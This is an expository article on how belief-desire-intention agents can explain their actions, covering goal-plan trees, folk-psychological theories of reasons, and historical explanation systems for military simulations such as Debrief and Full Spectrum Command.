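# Explaining the behavior of belief-desire-intention agents to their users

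## What a BDI agent is and what it means to explain one

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by matching its current beliefs and goals against a library of plans that programmers wrote in advance. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that in practical reasoning a person decides which of their possibly conflicting desires to pursue, and then decides how to achieve it. The Procedural Reasoning System brought the idea to software at about the same time. *BDI Agent Architectures*, a 2020 survey by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, covers some thirty years of languages and platforms that descend from that system.

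A BDI agent's actions can be explained the way people explain one another's, by beliefs and desires, whereas most research on explainable AI asks why a trained model gave a certain output for certain data. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this kind of explanation with a boy who opens a window because he believes someone is outside, or because he wants to see who it is. A BDI agent can log its beliefs and desires, so in principle it can answer "why did you do that?" by looking up the entries behind the action and putting them into English. How well this works depends on how the agent makes decisions.

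### Beliefs, goals and intentions

In a BDI agent, "belief", "desire" and "intention" are names for parts of a program. A belief is a statement the agent currently holds to be true of the world or of itself. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, say it can be represented as a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. They avoid the word "knowledge" because a belief can be wrong, for instance when a sensor is less accurate than the programmers assumed.

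A goal is a state or task the agent is currently trying to achieve. Rao and Georgeff use the term "desires" and allow an agent's desires to conflict. Their example is an air traffic system instructed to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and maximize runway use. It may not be possible to do all three. Later authors mostly treat "desire" and "goal" as the same thing.

The need for intentions is less obvious. Rao and Georgeff argue for them using the same air traffic case. The system calculates a landing sequence from the wind and the positions of the aircraft, but the wind can shift during the calculation and again while the pilots are flying to their assigned times. If the system recalculates at every change, it spends its time calculating and may still be out of date, but if it never recalculates, it will follow a sequence that no longer makes sense. They propose that the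 system store its chosen course of action and keep to it, reconsidering only when something significant happens. This stored course is the intention, a plan the agent has committed to and is carrying out.

The designer decides how firmly the agent commits. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, a "blindly committed" agent keeps to its plan by rejecting any new belief or desire that is at odds with it. A "single-minded" agent gives up a plan when its beliefs change, but not when its desires do. An "open-minded" agent gives one up in either case. A committed agent may do something at noon because of a choice it made at ten, based on beliefs it no longer holds, so a list of its beliefs at noon may not contain the reason.

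### The decision cycle

A plan, in this setting, is a written recipe with three parts: a trigger, a condition for use (the "context condition") and a list of steps. In the notation of AgentSpeak, a well-known BDI language, a plan for buying coffee could look like this:

`getCoffee : haveMoney ← goto(shop); pay(shop); getCoffee(shop)`

The trigger is the goal of getting coffee, the condition is the belief that the agent has money, and three steps follow the arrow. Steps can be actions in the world, changes to the agent's beliefs, or further goals, which need their own plans.

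The agent runs in a loop. It first collects new events, such as something it has sensed or a goal it has just acquired, and updates its beliefs. It then searches its library for plans whose trigger matches the event; programmers call these relevant. Relevant plans whose condition holds according to the agent's current beliefs are applicable. The agent commits to one applicable plan, which becomes an intention or part of one. Finally, it carries out a single step of an intention, and the loop starts again.

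De Silva and colleagues describe an intention as a stack of plans. When an event comes from outside, the chosen plan starts a new stack. When the event is a subgoal from another plan, the chosen plan goes on top of that plan's stack. The agent always works on the topmost plan. The stack therefore records what the agent is doing at any moment and for what purpose.

Plans can also fail. In many BDI languages, when a step fails, the plan that contains it fails too, and the agent then looks for another way to reach the plan's goal. The goal itself fails only if no alternative remains, and the failure then passes up to any plan that included the goal as a step.

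### The goal-plan tree

Loops and stacks are awkward to reason about on paper, so researchers draw the plan library as a goal-plan tree, a diagram of how goals break down into subgoals and actions. The goal directly above an action is its parent goal. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives a compact definition:

```
GT    ::= (ActionName, Pre, Post) | (GoalName, Type, Child+)
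Child ::= (Cond, GT)
Type  ::= all | seq | one | sone | xone
```

A tree (GT) is thus either an action or a goal. An action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can do it, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. A goal has a type and at least one child, and each child may come with a condition. The type tells the agent how to treat the children:

- **Do all** (`all`): carry out every child, in any order.
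- **Do in order** (`seq`): carry out every child in the given sequence.
- **Do one** (`one`): pick one child whose condition holds, and carry out only that.

The two remaining types are variants of "do one". With `sone`, the agent tries the children in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition holds. With `xone`, the conditions exclude one another, so at most one child is a candidate. These differences matter when someone asks for a reason. At a plain "do one" node, the agent may have passed over an option that was open to it, and a listener may want to know why, whereas at an `xone` node it had no other option.

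A goal for which the plan library has several plans becomes a "do one" node in the tree, with one child per plan and each plan's context condition attached to its child. The steps of a plan usually become a "do in order" node. The tree covers everything the agent might do. Showing what it did in a particular run requires an execution trace, a time-ordered record of the agent's beliefs, goals, plan choices and actions.

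### Getting coffee

One small tree recurs throughout the literature on explaining choices. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, tell it as the story of Jo, an academic on a visit to another university who needs coffee to function. The top goal, getting coffee, is a "do one" node with three children, and each child is a "do in order" node:

| Way to get coffee | Steps, in order | Condition | Quality | Price |
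|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | get a staff card, go to the kitchen, get coffee | a staff card is available | bad | free |
| Ann's office | go to the office, get a coffee pod, get coffee | Ann is in her office | good | free |
| Shop | go to the shop, pay, get coffee | the agent has money | very good | high |

Getting a staff card is itself a goal and another "do one" node. The agent can take its own card, if it has one, or a colleague's, if the colleague is available. Pre- and postconditions link the actions. After taking a card, the agent holds one, and after going to the kitchen, it is there. Both are preconditions for using the kitchen machine.

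Conditions determine which options are available, but the agent also needs a way to choose among them. Winikoff and colleagues describe each option by its quality, its price and its distance from the agent, and give the agent a ranking of these attributes. Jo ranks quality first, then low price, then nearness.

In the run that Winikoff uses in the 2026 paper, the agent has money and its own card, a colleague's card is available, and Ann is out. The decision cycle above then proceeds as follows.

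On the first pass, the event is a new goal, to get coffee. All three plans have a matching trigger, but the office plan does not apply because the agent believes Ann is not in her office. The agent commits to the kitchen plan over the shop plan. The first step of that plan is to get a staff card. This is a goal, not an action, so the agent adds it to the queue as a new event. On the second pass, the agent finds two applicable plans for getting a card. It commits to using its own, puts that plan on top of the stack, and takes the card. On the third pass it goes to the kitchen, and on the fourth it gets the coffee.

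The trace contains three actions: take own card, go to the kitchen, get coffee. The agent chose the kitchen over the shop and its own card over the colleague's. Ann's office was never an available option.

By Jo's ranking in the original story, an agent with money and no access to Ann's pods should walk to the shop, because the shop's coffee is better. In the 2026 run, the agent drinks the bad coffee instead. Both choices fit the same tree and differ only because of the agents' preferences. Winikoff and colleagues allow for agents that accept worse coffee because it is cheaper and closer, and the agent in the run must have similar preferences. Somebody who knew the tree and all the agent's beliefs, but not its preferences, could not say why it went to the kitchen.

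### How people explain what people do

Suppose someone asks the agent why it took its own card. The hope that a BDI agent can give a natural answer depends on a theory of how people explain their own and each other's actions. Most of this literature uses the psychologist Bertram Malle's version of that theory.

*Folk Theory of Mind* (Malle, 2005) starts from the distinction people make between intentional and unintentional behavior. They count an action as intentional when the person wanted an outcome, believed the action would lead to it, intended to do it, had the skill, and was aware of doing it. They explain unintentional behavior simply by what caused it. Mental states can appear in explanations of both kinds. "She bought milk because she wanted to make a cake" gives the woman's reason for acting. "She was nervous because she really wanted to win the game" also mentions a desire, but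 that desire caused her nervousness without her deciding to be nervous.

People mostly explain intentional actions by citing reasons, which in Malle's account are the mental states in light of which the person formed the intention. These reasons can be desires, beliefs or valuings. A student who explains her choice of major by saying that she wants to go to graduate school in counseling psychology cites a desire. If she adds that psychology is the right background for it, she cites a belief. A valuing is a positive or negative attitude toward the action or its outcome, such as liking snow.

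Reasons differ from other causes in two ways. First, they are subjective, which means they describe the situation as the person saw it. "She rushed off because she thought she was late for class" explains the rushing even if she had plenty of time. Second, they are rational, which means they must make the action a sensible thing to do. Because listeners assume this, a speaker can usually give one reason and let them infer the rest. In this example, listeners don't need to be told that the woman also wanted to be on time and believed that hurrying would help. A program that prints every belief and goal behind an action therefore explains it in a way people rarely do.

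Besides giving the agent's reason, people can explain an intentional action in two other ways. The first is to cite the background of the reason. In *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, Knobe and Malle use the example of Jessie, who punished her son. "She thought he broke the window" gives her reason, while "she is a tyrant" gives a fact about her that may have led to the reason but that she would never have used in deciding. The second is to say what made the action possible, as in "she hit her free throws because she had practiced all week". Malle puts the share of reason explanations at about 80%.

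Malle's account fits a BDI agent closely. Beliefs correspond to the agent's stored beliefs, desires to its goals, and intentions to its stored course of action. Malle writes that in everyday thinking an intention differs from a desire in that it concerns one's own action, results from some reasoning and brings a commitment to act. Rao and Georgeff wanted nearly the same things from the stored course of action in their air traffic system. The agent's reasons are also subjective, since it acts on its belief that Ann is out whether or not she is. The agent with the card could say that it wanted kitchen coffee (a goal), that it had a card of its own (a belief), and that it preferred using this card to borrowing one (a valuing). Winikoff and colleagues define rules that compute such answers from the coffee tree.

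The fit is looser for valuings. The standard BDI design has no slot for them, so Winikoff and colleagues had to add one. Their version is narrower than Malle's. In the coffee tree, a valuing is a comparison between two options, whereas a person can like snow without comparing it to anything. Valuings are also "rather infrequent" among the reasons in human explanations, according to Knobe and Malle, who report on six studies with over 600 participants and more than 5,000 explanations. Valuings could still be useful in an agent's answer, but the evidence for that has to come from studies of agents.

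Preconditions are another difficulty. BDI researchers often cite an enabling belief, such as "I had a card", that had to hold before the agent could take an action or adopt a plan. In Malle's terms, such a belief is partly a reason and partly a statement of what made the action possible, and people normally distinguish the two.

Reasons also have a background, which for a person is upbringing, character or mood. For the agent it is mostly the programmer, who wrote the plans and set the preferences. The programmer's own reasons appear nowhere in the tree, so the agent can report that it prefers free coffee but not why the programmer gave it that preference.

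In the same six studies, people who explained their own actions offered about one and a half times as many reasons as observers did, and far more beliefs than desires. Observers gave slightly more desires than beliefs. Knobe and Malle suggest that this is because observers can often guess a desire from general social knowledge, while beliefs tend to be particular to the person who acted. A BDI agent is in the position of the person who acted, with access to its own records, and its user is the observer. On this view, the user could probably have guessed the goal of getting coffee, so it is more useful to tell them that Ann was out. This is an inference from how people talk to each other, however, and an agent's users may want something else.

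### Liked, useful and faithful

"Is this a good explanation?" can mean at least three things, and a study that answers one of them may leave the others open.

Calling an explanation good can mean that people like it. Researchers test this by showing people several explanations of the same action and asking them to rank or rate them. A "preferred" explanation is only one that people choose over the alternatives.

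An explanation can be judged by its usefulness, meaning whether people who have it do better at something than people who do not. They might predict the agent's next action more accurately, notice a mistake sooner or work with the agent more smoothly. Winikoff calls explanations "effective" if they support transparency and appropriate trust. An explanation that leads people to trust and rely on an agent that keeps getting things wrong does not help them. Sado and colleagues similarly want users to understand what the agent can and cannot do. Usefulness is harder to measure than preference, and many studies only ask people whether they feel they understand. Their answers are opinions about usefulness, which fall somewhere between a preference rating and a test of performance.

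Finally, it can mean that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it cites what actually produced the action in that run. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX*, stress the difference between what an agent did at runtime and what its abstract plans suggest it should have done. Suppose the agent says that it went to the kitchen because it had no money for the shop, when in fact it had money. Users may like this explanation because it is short and sensible, but it is false. Repetition can cause a subtler error. Suppose the agent fetches coffee at nine, when Ann is out, and again at three, when she is in. Both trips pass through the same branch of the tree, so only a timestamped record shows that her absence explains only the morning trip.

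Preferences are the easiest part of an explanation to get wrong without noticing. "I preferred the kitchen to the shop" is faithful if the agent compared the two. If the programmer had it take the first applicable plan in the file, and the kitchen plan came first, the sentence describes a comparison that never happened. A user would have no way to tell, and neither would a researcher who only asked users what they thought. To find out, the researcher would have to compare the explanation with the program and its execution trace.

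## The 1990s claim that experts can follow an agent built from beliefs and goals

Developers first expected BDI agents to be understandable to experts in the work that the agents simulated or took over. They argued that pilots and air traffic controllers already describe their work in terms of goals, situations and tactics, which resemble the goals, conditions and plans that make up a BDI program. Experts should therefore be able to help write such an agent, read what others have written, and correct mistakes in it.

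### What the developers reported

Rao and Georgeff based part of the claim on storing an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions in separate data structures. A designer can specify a system in these terms without using any such structures. Rao and Georgeff chose to use them because this is "useful when the system must communicate with humans or other software agents". They also expected it to make systems easier to build, maintain and verify.

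They also claimed from experience that "end-users can encode their knowledge directly in terms of basic mental attitudes", without first mastering a low-level programming language. Their example was an air combat simulation in which Fortran rules had modeled the pilots' reasoning. After plans replaced the rules, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day.

That is a large improvement, but the developers reported it themselves, for one project, and the vocabulary of beliefs and goals may not explain it. The project also moved from a low-level language to a high-level one, and Rao and Georgeff credit the ability to add plans one at a time without changing the existing ones. Either could have saved weeks even if no pilot ever looked at a plan. Rao and Georgeff do not say whether pilots or programmers made the quick changes, and they give no similar figure for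 air traffic controllers, although their air traffic system was then on trial at Sydney airport.

*Simulating Fighter Pilots* (Heinze, Papasimeon and colleagues, 2008) reports that the Australian defense research organization had been developing agents for its simulations since 1990. An earlier paper from the same program, *Interchanging Agents and Humans in Military Simulation* (Heinze, Goss and colleagues, 2002), describes two systems for studying maritime surveillance and patrol. Agents made the tactical decisions in one system, and air force crews took their place in the other. The designers did not distinguish between agents and humans until they implemented the systems, and they found it easier to add humans to a system designed for agents than to add agents to one designed for humans.

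Here the experts filled the agents' roles. This suggests that the same description of a job can apply to a person and a program, which gives some support to the shared vocabulary. But a crew member can take over an agent's job without understanding how the agent did it.

The developers' claim combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that experts can supply the knowledge for an agent, which an interviewer can test by trying to build one from what they say. The second is that experts can read the finished plans and find the mistakes in them. The third is that experts can understand a particular run, in which the agent chose one plan over another because of what it believed at that moment. An expert might be able to do the first but not the other two.

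### Supplying the knowledge

Emma Norling, who built BDI models of human players of a computer game, gave the claim a theoretical basis in the 2004 paper *Folk Psychology for Human Modelling*. The paper argued that BDI agents had succeeded as models of people because their design is based on folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe, want and intend. Experts therefore describe their reasoning in terms close to those the programmer needs. In Norling's experience, this made it easier to capture their knowledge, represent it and debug the result. Norling conceded that the basic design leaves out many general features of human reasoning, and proposed extending it in ways that would keep the match with everyday language.

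Four years later, Norling was more critical of how the field had used the argument. Norling (2008) wrote in *What Should the Agent Know?* that papers on BDI models often mention the natural fit with experts' language but give little detail about how researchers got the knowledge from the experts, which takes "more than a casual conversation".

Norling's method came from cognitive task analysis, a family of interview techniques that focus on why people do things rather than on the procedure they follow. The experts were players of Quake 2, a shooting game in which players collect weapons and hunt one another through a three-dimensional map. Three volunteers first played a tournament, which showed that one lacked the necessary expertise, so Norling modeled the other two.

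In the first interview, Norling asked each player about the phases of a game and the main goals in each, then drew the answers as a diagram for the player to approve. Later interviews covered the phases in detail, with questions about expertise ("What makes a good sniping spot?"), hypothetical situations and incidents the player remembered. After each interview, Norling identified the player's goals, plans and the things the player held beliefs about, then asked the player about what was missing.

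One player explained that a lift makes a noise when it starts, so that somebody waiting at the top can throw grenades into it before it arrives. Players also exploit this habit. They send the lift up empty, run round by another route and shoot the person who is busy throwing grenades. Norling took two plans from this. In the notation used earlier for buying coffee, the first could read:

`heardLift : atTop & haveGrenades ← throwGrenades(lift)`

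The player's account was incomplete. Norling still had to ask whether someone using the trick simply assumes an opponent is waiting at the top, and how they choose between two routes that would both get them there in time.

The interviews also left out details the game needed. The players spoke of moving to a doorway or firing into a lift shaft, but not of the keystrokes and mouse movements involved, which they made without thinking. Norling had to get these details from other sources, and warned against using the technique for any modeling language that needs subconscious parts of reasoning, because experts generally can't readily access them.

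This is better evidence than a developer's recollection, because the method is documented, other people could repeat it, and it produced two models. It does not show that BDI terms made the work easier, since Norling did not build the same models another way to compare. Also, the players approved a diagram of the game's phases, which is much less than checking the plans.

### When experts are wrong about their own reasoning

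Norling's warning about subconscious reasoning leads to a more serious objection, that people may be mistaken even about the reasoning they think they can report. The best-known case for this is a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked for their reasons often give a plausible theory of why someone would act that way, and mistake it for a memory of their own thinking.

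A fighter pilot asked why they broke off an attack might likewise give the textbook reason when the real one was a habit they had never noticed. An agent built from that interview would then act on the textbook reason instead of the habit.

A model can make an agent's behavior intelligible without being psychologically accurate. Suppose a player says, "I retreat when my health is low", and is wrong about this. A programmer turns the statement into a plan with low health as its condition, and the agent retreats when its health falls below a threshold. The explanation "I retreated because my health was low" is faithful to the agent because the agent runs on the player's theory, even though the same explanation would be false of the player.

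The reply is less useful to the people who paid for the simulations. They wanted to know what real pilots would do, including in situations nobody had seen before, which is Norling's reason for modeling the pilots' reasoning. If a pilot's account of that reasoning is wrong, the agent may behave convincingly in familiar situations but misleadingly in new ones, and its clear explanations will make the error harder to suspect.

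How closely experts' decision-making resembles choosing from a plan library is therefore a separate question, and there is a little evidence on it. *Agent Oriented Modelling of Tactical Decision Making* (Evertsz, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2015) cites Project Nemo, the only accessible study of how submarine commanders make decisions. It found that commanders had a stock of familiar situations, each with tactics that had worked in it, and did not search through a large space of possibilities. This is close to how a BDI agent picks a plan, but one study of one profession can't establish how far experts in general decide this way.

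Researchers who wanted psychological accuracy had to add to the BDI design. Norling and Ritter (2004) proposed COJACK, an extension of the BDI language JACK that constrains agents to reason and act in a psychologically plausible way. Its parameters adjust how an agent processes information, so performance can vary between agents and in the same agent over time. This probably makes the agents' behavior harder to explain. If a parameter for tiredness, say, changes which plan an agent chooses, an explanation that mentions only beliefs and goals will leave out part of the cause.

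### Reading the plans

The evidence on whether people can read a finished BDI program is less encouraging, and some of it comes from supporters of the design. Evertsz and colleagues agree that BDI languages improved on Fortran for modeling tactics. But in 20 years of working with groups who build such models, they repeatedly saw analysts struggle to reuse one another's work. It was "not unusual" for an analyst to write a model from scratch rather than try to understand a colleague's. The analysts they were working with at the time had more than 15 years' experience of agent-based simulation. If these analysts found the code hard to follow, a submarine commander with no programming experience is unlikely to understand it more easily.

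Evertsz and colleagues attribute the difficulty to tactics, which mix long-term goals with sudden changes of course in response to events. The separation between plans may also contribute. Rao and Georgeff valued this separation because a programmer can add a plan without changing the others, but a reader has to work out how dozens of plans combine, which no single plan shows.

Their remedy was the Tactics Development Framework (TDF), a method and software tool for designing an agent in diagrams before coding it. The designer begins with a mission, which has an objective, constraints, known risks, opportunities and a set of "storylines" for how events might unfold. In a storyline about an incoming torpedo, for example, the agent detects the torpedo and then has the goals of estimating its bearing and distance, deploying countermeasures and evading it, in that order. From the storylines, the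 designer works out goals and then diagrams the individual plans. The diagrams are partly meant to let military experts criticize them early and catch tactics the analyst has misunderstood. This repeats the 1990s claim, except that the expert now reads a diagram made for the purpose instead of the program.

Evertsz and colleagues had undersea warfare analysts assess TDF. The analysts had used UML, the standard set of diagrams for describing software, for years and found it inadequate. In a separate pilot study, the researchers compared TDF and UML designs for a simple scenario with unmanned aircraft. They concluded that TDF brings significant benefits to people who build and maintain models of tactics. In a journal article of the same year, *A framework for modelling tactical decision-making in autonomous systems*, Evertsz, Thangarajah and colleagues (2015) state more specifically that TDF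 "offers better comprehension of tactics designs than UML".

This comparison supports the claim about reading better than testimony does. It can show that one way of drawing a design is clearer than another, but not that agents built from beliefs and goals are easier to understand than other programs. Evertsz and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, and the benefit they report is to modelers. A later book on the method, *Practical Modelling of Dynamic Decision Making* by Evertsz, Thangarajah and Ly, presents the diagrams as "intuitive to domain experts", but a study of modelers does not establish that.

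### Understanding a particular run

The claim that people can follow what an agent does in a particular run had mainly philosophical support. Daniel Dennett pointed out that we can often predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and called this the intentional stance. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves better by asking which move would help it win than by tracing its circuits. Dennett called anything whose behavior we can usefully predict this way an "intentional system", whatever it is made of.

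This explains why people find it natural to talk about an agent's goals, but it gives BDI agents no advantage, since an observer could take the same stance toward the pilots in the old Fortran simulation. The advantage of a BDI agent is that its program stores its beliefs and goals, so an observer's guesses about them can be checked.

A user who takes the stance also assumes that the agent will do the sensible thing, but a BDI agent can do only what its plans allow. In Rao and Georgeff's air traffic system, an aircraft can meet its arrival time in many ways, such as by flying low at full speed, but the programmers gave the aircraft agents only the most fuel-efficient routes. A controller who wondered why an agent had not flown low and fast would find no belief or goal that ruled it out, because that option was never in the plan library. The agent that decides the landing order could also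 surprise a controller, because it can stay committed to that order after the wind changes.

Experts can also use the same words to mean different things. Both of Norling's players talked about having enough health to keep fighting. One tried to stay above roughly 60 percent, and the other ran away at about 25 percent. If an agent modeled on the first player reports that it retreated because its health was low, the second player will understand the sentence but imagine lower health than the agent had.

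None of the early developers' reports describes a test of whether experts who watched a run could explain why the agent acted as it did. In 2021 Sado and colleagues still called it "straightforward" to generate explanations from a BDI agent's stored beliefs and goals, though they added that not every one of these helps the listener. *A Framework for Engineering Human/Agent Teaming Systems* (Evertsz and Thangarajah, 2020) deals more directly with understanding a single run. It proposes showing the design diagrams to the human members of a team while the agents are working, with the content adapted to the current situation, and hypothesizes that this would be useful.

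## Explaining simulated pilots and soldiers, 1994 to 2006

An expert can read a plan to see what an agent might do. After an exercise, a trainee usually wants to know why a simulated pilot fired at a particular moment, which also depends on what the pilot believed then. Watching the exercise may not show the reason. *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a simulated rifleman who never checks the rules of engagement before firing. An observer may have to watch many runs before the rifleman happens to fire when the rules forbid it. Asking about a single shot might expose the fault at once.

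After a live exercise, the US Army holds an after-action review in which the soldiers who took part, including those who played the enemy, explain what they did and why. Simulated soldiers also took part in exercises but could not explain their actions in the review. Several American research groups tried to give them this ability. None of the agents the groups worked with used a BDI language, but the problems they met also arise for BDI agents.

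### How Debrief replayed a decision

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) presented Debrief, which answers questions about the missions of TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot. The pilot runs on Soar, a rule-based architecture that has goals but is not a BDI language. A Soar program describes its current situation in working memory as a set of attributes and values. Its rules propose and select "operators", which include actions, such as using weapons, and conclusions about the situation. When the rules don't determine what to do next, Soar creates a subgoal to work it out.

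The attributes in working memory roughly correspond to a BDI agent's beliefs, but Soar has no library of written plans where Debrief could look up a reason. A Soar program also can't inspect its own rules. Soar's designers chose this restriction because people also have trouble observing how their own memory works. Debrief therefore has to find the reasons for a decision by experiment.

Johnson's example is a combat air patrol. A fighter flies in a loop, scanning for enemy aircraft, and its radar picks up an unidentified plane, or "bogey". A surveillance aircraft, the E2C, confirms that the bogey is hostile. The fighter closes in, destroys it with a missile and goes back to its patrol. Afterwards the user asks Debrief to describe the mission and gets a list of statements. The user selects one, "I started using my weapons", and asks for an explanation.

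To support later questions, Debrief makes a record during the mission whenever the pilot applies an operator that the developers marked as explainable. Each record contains the operator and every attribute that has changed since the previous record. A typical mission produces several hundred records, whereas a full log of the pilot's reasoning would contain more than 6,000 rule firings.

Debrief uses the records to rebuild the situation in which the pilot chose to use its weapons. It disconnects the pilot's decision-making from the simulator, so that the pilot cannot move an aircraft, and lets the pilot decide again. The pilot should make the same choice, but it may not, because Debrief saves a situation only after the pilot has selected an operator, which may already have changed the situation. If the choice differs, Debrief looks for a mixture of the saved situation and the one recorded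 just before it that leads the pilot to make the original choice.

Debrief then removes attributes one at a time and reruns the decision. If the pilot chooses something else, the missing attribute mattered. If that attribute describes an object with attributes of its own, Debrief tests those too. In the example, Debrief needed two reruns to establish that the bogey mattered and five more to find out which facts about it mattered. The rule Debrief learned from this decision lists those facts: the bogey was the main threat, the pilot had contact with it and knew it to be hostile, the rules of engagement allowed an attack, and the pilot had already chosen its path for the interception.

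A rerun that ends differently also shows what the pilot might have done instead. In this example, Debrief added to its explanation that, in slightly different circumstances, the pilot might have flown toward the bogey to shorten the distance.

Soar turns the result of each rerun into a new rule. If the pilot later uses its weapons for the same reasons, these rules supply the answer, and Debrief has to rerun the decision only for features of the situation that are new. The learned rules connect a situation directly to a decision, without the steps in between. This keeps out of the explanation the programming details that people had often complained about in earlier systems that printed the rules they had used. Johnson found that the learning sped up explanation within a single mission, but had not yet tested whether it helped from one mission to the next.

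The user can also ask about the reasons in an explanation. One of the pilot's reasons was "ROE was achieved", meaning that the rules of engagement permitted an attack. When the user asks about this belief, Debrief searches its records for the moment the pilot formed it, identifies the operator at work and analyzes that decision in the same way. It reports that the pilot knew the bogey was hostile, had identified it electronically and had confirmation from the E2C. The user can trace the pilot's reasoning back step by step, as far as they like.

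### What the replay could miss

This method is valuable because it runs the pilot's own decision-making. If removing a fact changes the choice, the choice depended on that fact. For this reason, later work on testing whether explanations are faithful also uses replay.

The method is weaker at finding every factor behind a decision. Johnson notes that if the pilot acted because something was absent, there may be no attribute to remove, so Debrief can overlook the reason. Developers can prevent this by storing an explicit value, such as "unknown", for missing information.

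Debrief can also miss reasons because it removes only one attribute at a time. Suppose the pilot would turn for home if it was low on fuel or out of missiles, and it was both. Removing either fact would leave the decision unchanged, so Debrief would count neither as a reason.

The example also leaves out goals. When Debrief reran the decision, it varied the facts but kept the task of intercepting the bogey fixed. The resulting explanation therefore includes beliefs and earlier decisions but not the purpose of the weapons. A fighter pilot hardly needs to be told the purpose, but a novice asking about a less obvious action might.

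Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief during its development. Johnson reports that the explanations were "extremely helpful" for checking the simulated pilot's behavior and building confidence in it. The reservists often wanted to challenge statements within an explanation, so Johnson added the questions about beliefs. They did not much mind Debrief's clumsy English. Their reactions are good evidence that experts wanted such a tool, but weak evidence that it improved their judgment, since Johnson does not give the number of pilots or compare them with others who had no explanations.

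### Full Spectrum Command

A decade later, the training game Full Spectrum Command gave army captains a simpler way to question simulated soldiers. The player leads a light infantry company of about 120 soldiers. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) describe the game in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*. They borrowed Debrief's idea of logging the agents and examining the log afterwards, but not its reruns, which depended on Soar. Core and colleagues credit them with coining the term "explainable artificial intelligence".

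The player gives orders to platoons, and the game breaks each order into smaller tasks. A platoon ordered to clear a building splits into a squad that secures the perimeter and a larger group that assaults the building. The assault group clears one floor at a time, small teams clear the rooms on each floor, and each soldier receives a position to move to. These tasks form something much like a goal-plan tree, but the player supplies only the top. Van Lent and colleagues worried that players would think their orders made no difference, or would blame the game for their own mistakes.

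The game logged five kinds of event: a soldier firing, the creation of a unit, a change to a unit, the assignment of a task and a change in a task's status. A mission lasted between 30 minutes and two hours and produced thousands or tens of thousands of records. The explanation system used these records to mark important moments on a timeline, such as casualties, first contact with the enemy, and the start and end of each platoon's task. The player could go to any moment of the replay, click on a friendly soldier and choose among five questions about the soldier's platoon.

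| Question about the platoon | What the answer contained |
|---|---|
| What is its mission? | The task and its steps, such as securing the perimeter and assaulting the building |
| What is its mission status? | Whether the task and each step were active, complete or waiting |
| How is its task organized? | The squads and the number of soldiers in each |
| How many soldiers are in it? | The total, with the numbers killed and wounded |
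| What is its ammunition status? | A color code for each type of weapon |

None of these are "why" questions, although the log could have supported simple answers to them. Each new task's record identified the task above it, which would have been enough to explain that a squad was securing the perimeter because its platoon was clearing the building.

But van Lent and colleagues wanted to answer a harder question: "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?" The game stored the order of the two steps but not the reason for it. They considered writing a reason into every task, but thought this was too much work because someone would have to rewrite the reason whenever the task changed. They preferred to store the basic principles of infantry tactics and have a planning program derive the tasks from them. The system could then answer the question by retracing the derivation.

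Early versions of the game also answered questions about squads and smaller teams. The developers removed this feature, partly to keep the player's attention on the platoons and partly because the answers revealed behavior that did not match army doctrine. Players could not have noticed the mismatch by watching. Removing the explanations only hid the problem, and the developers could have used them to find and fix it.

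### When the simulator stores no motives

The same institute at the University of Southern California then tried to build an explanation system that would work with more than one simulator. *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring* (Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues, 2005) describes how they connected it to Full Spectrum Command and to the OneSAF Objective System, an army simulator then in development. The system needed definitions of everything the soldiers could do, a description of the scenario, and a record of how the simulated world changed. It stored these in a database, offered the user a menu of questions, and used templates to phrase the answers in English.

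*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring* (Lane, Core and colleagues, 2005) shows how a student might use it. The student finds that an enemy soldier, Gligoric, was unhurt at one point in the exercise and dead less than two minutes later. The student suspects Private Evans's team, rewinds the exercise and asks Evans what he is shooting at. Evans gives the target's distance and direction from a door. A student who asks the right soldiers the right questions can reconstruct what happened, but has to work out why without help.

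Gomboc and colleagues give the example of a team of soldiers clearing a room. Before they go in, one throws a grenade to suppress enemy fire. The simulator stored the throw as a step in the room-clearing procedure but did not store its purpose. The system therefore could not answer "Why did you throw a grenade into the room?" or suggest other ways of suppressing fire. Gomboc and colleagues report a "total absence of why-style questions" that the system could answer in either simulator.

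The explanation system could not explain some behavior at all. Code that it could not read decided which soldiers entered first. A separate component made soldiers fire whenever they saw an enemy, had ammunition and were allowed to shoot, whatever task they were carrying out. Explaining such a shot by the soldier's current task would sound reasonable but could easily be wrong.

The logs also caused errors. OneSAF did not record which larger task a unit was carrying out, so the researchers entered the phases of the mission by hand and combined them with the original plan. The answers were wrong if events departed from the plan, for instance if a unit had to withdraw. The log from Full Spectrum Command, by contrast, was too detailed. In one case, the game created a task and updated it four times within 0.002 seconds, just to fill in its definition. A system that treated each update as a new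 decision would wrongly report that a soldier kept changing his mind.

Gomboc and colleagues concluded that designers should plan for explanation from the start. They recommended that simulators store goals, preconditions and effects in a form other programs can read, and that logs record which subgoal each planned action served and which conditions triggered each reaction.

Core and colleagues set out three options for existing simulators. If the simulator represents goals, preconditions and effects, the explanation system can import them automatically. If it uses rules, someone has to mark which parts of each rule are real preconditions and effects and which are bookkeeping. If it uses only procedures, an expert has to write the missing goals by hand. The last option works with any simulator, but whoever changes the agent's behavior must also update the handwritten description, or the explanations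 become inaccurate.

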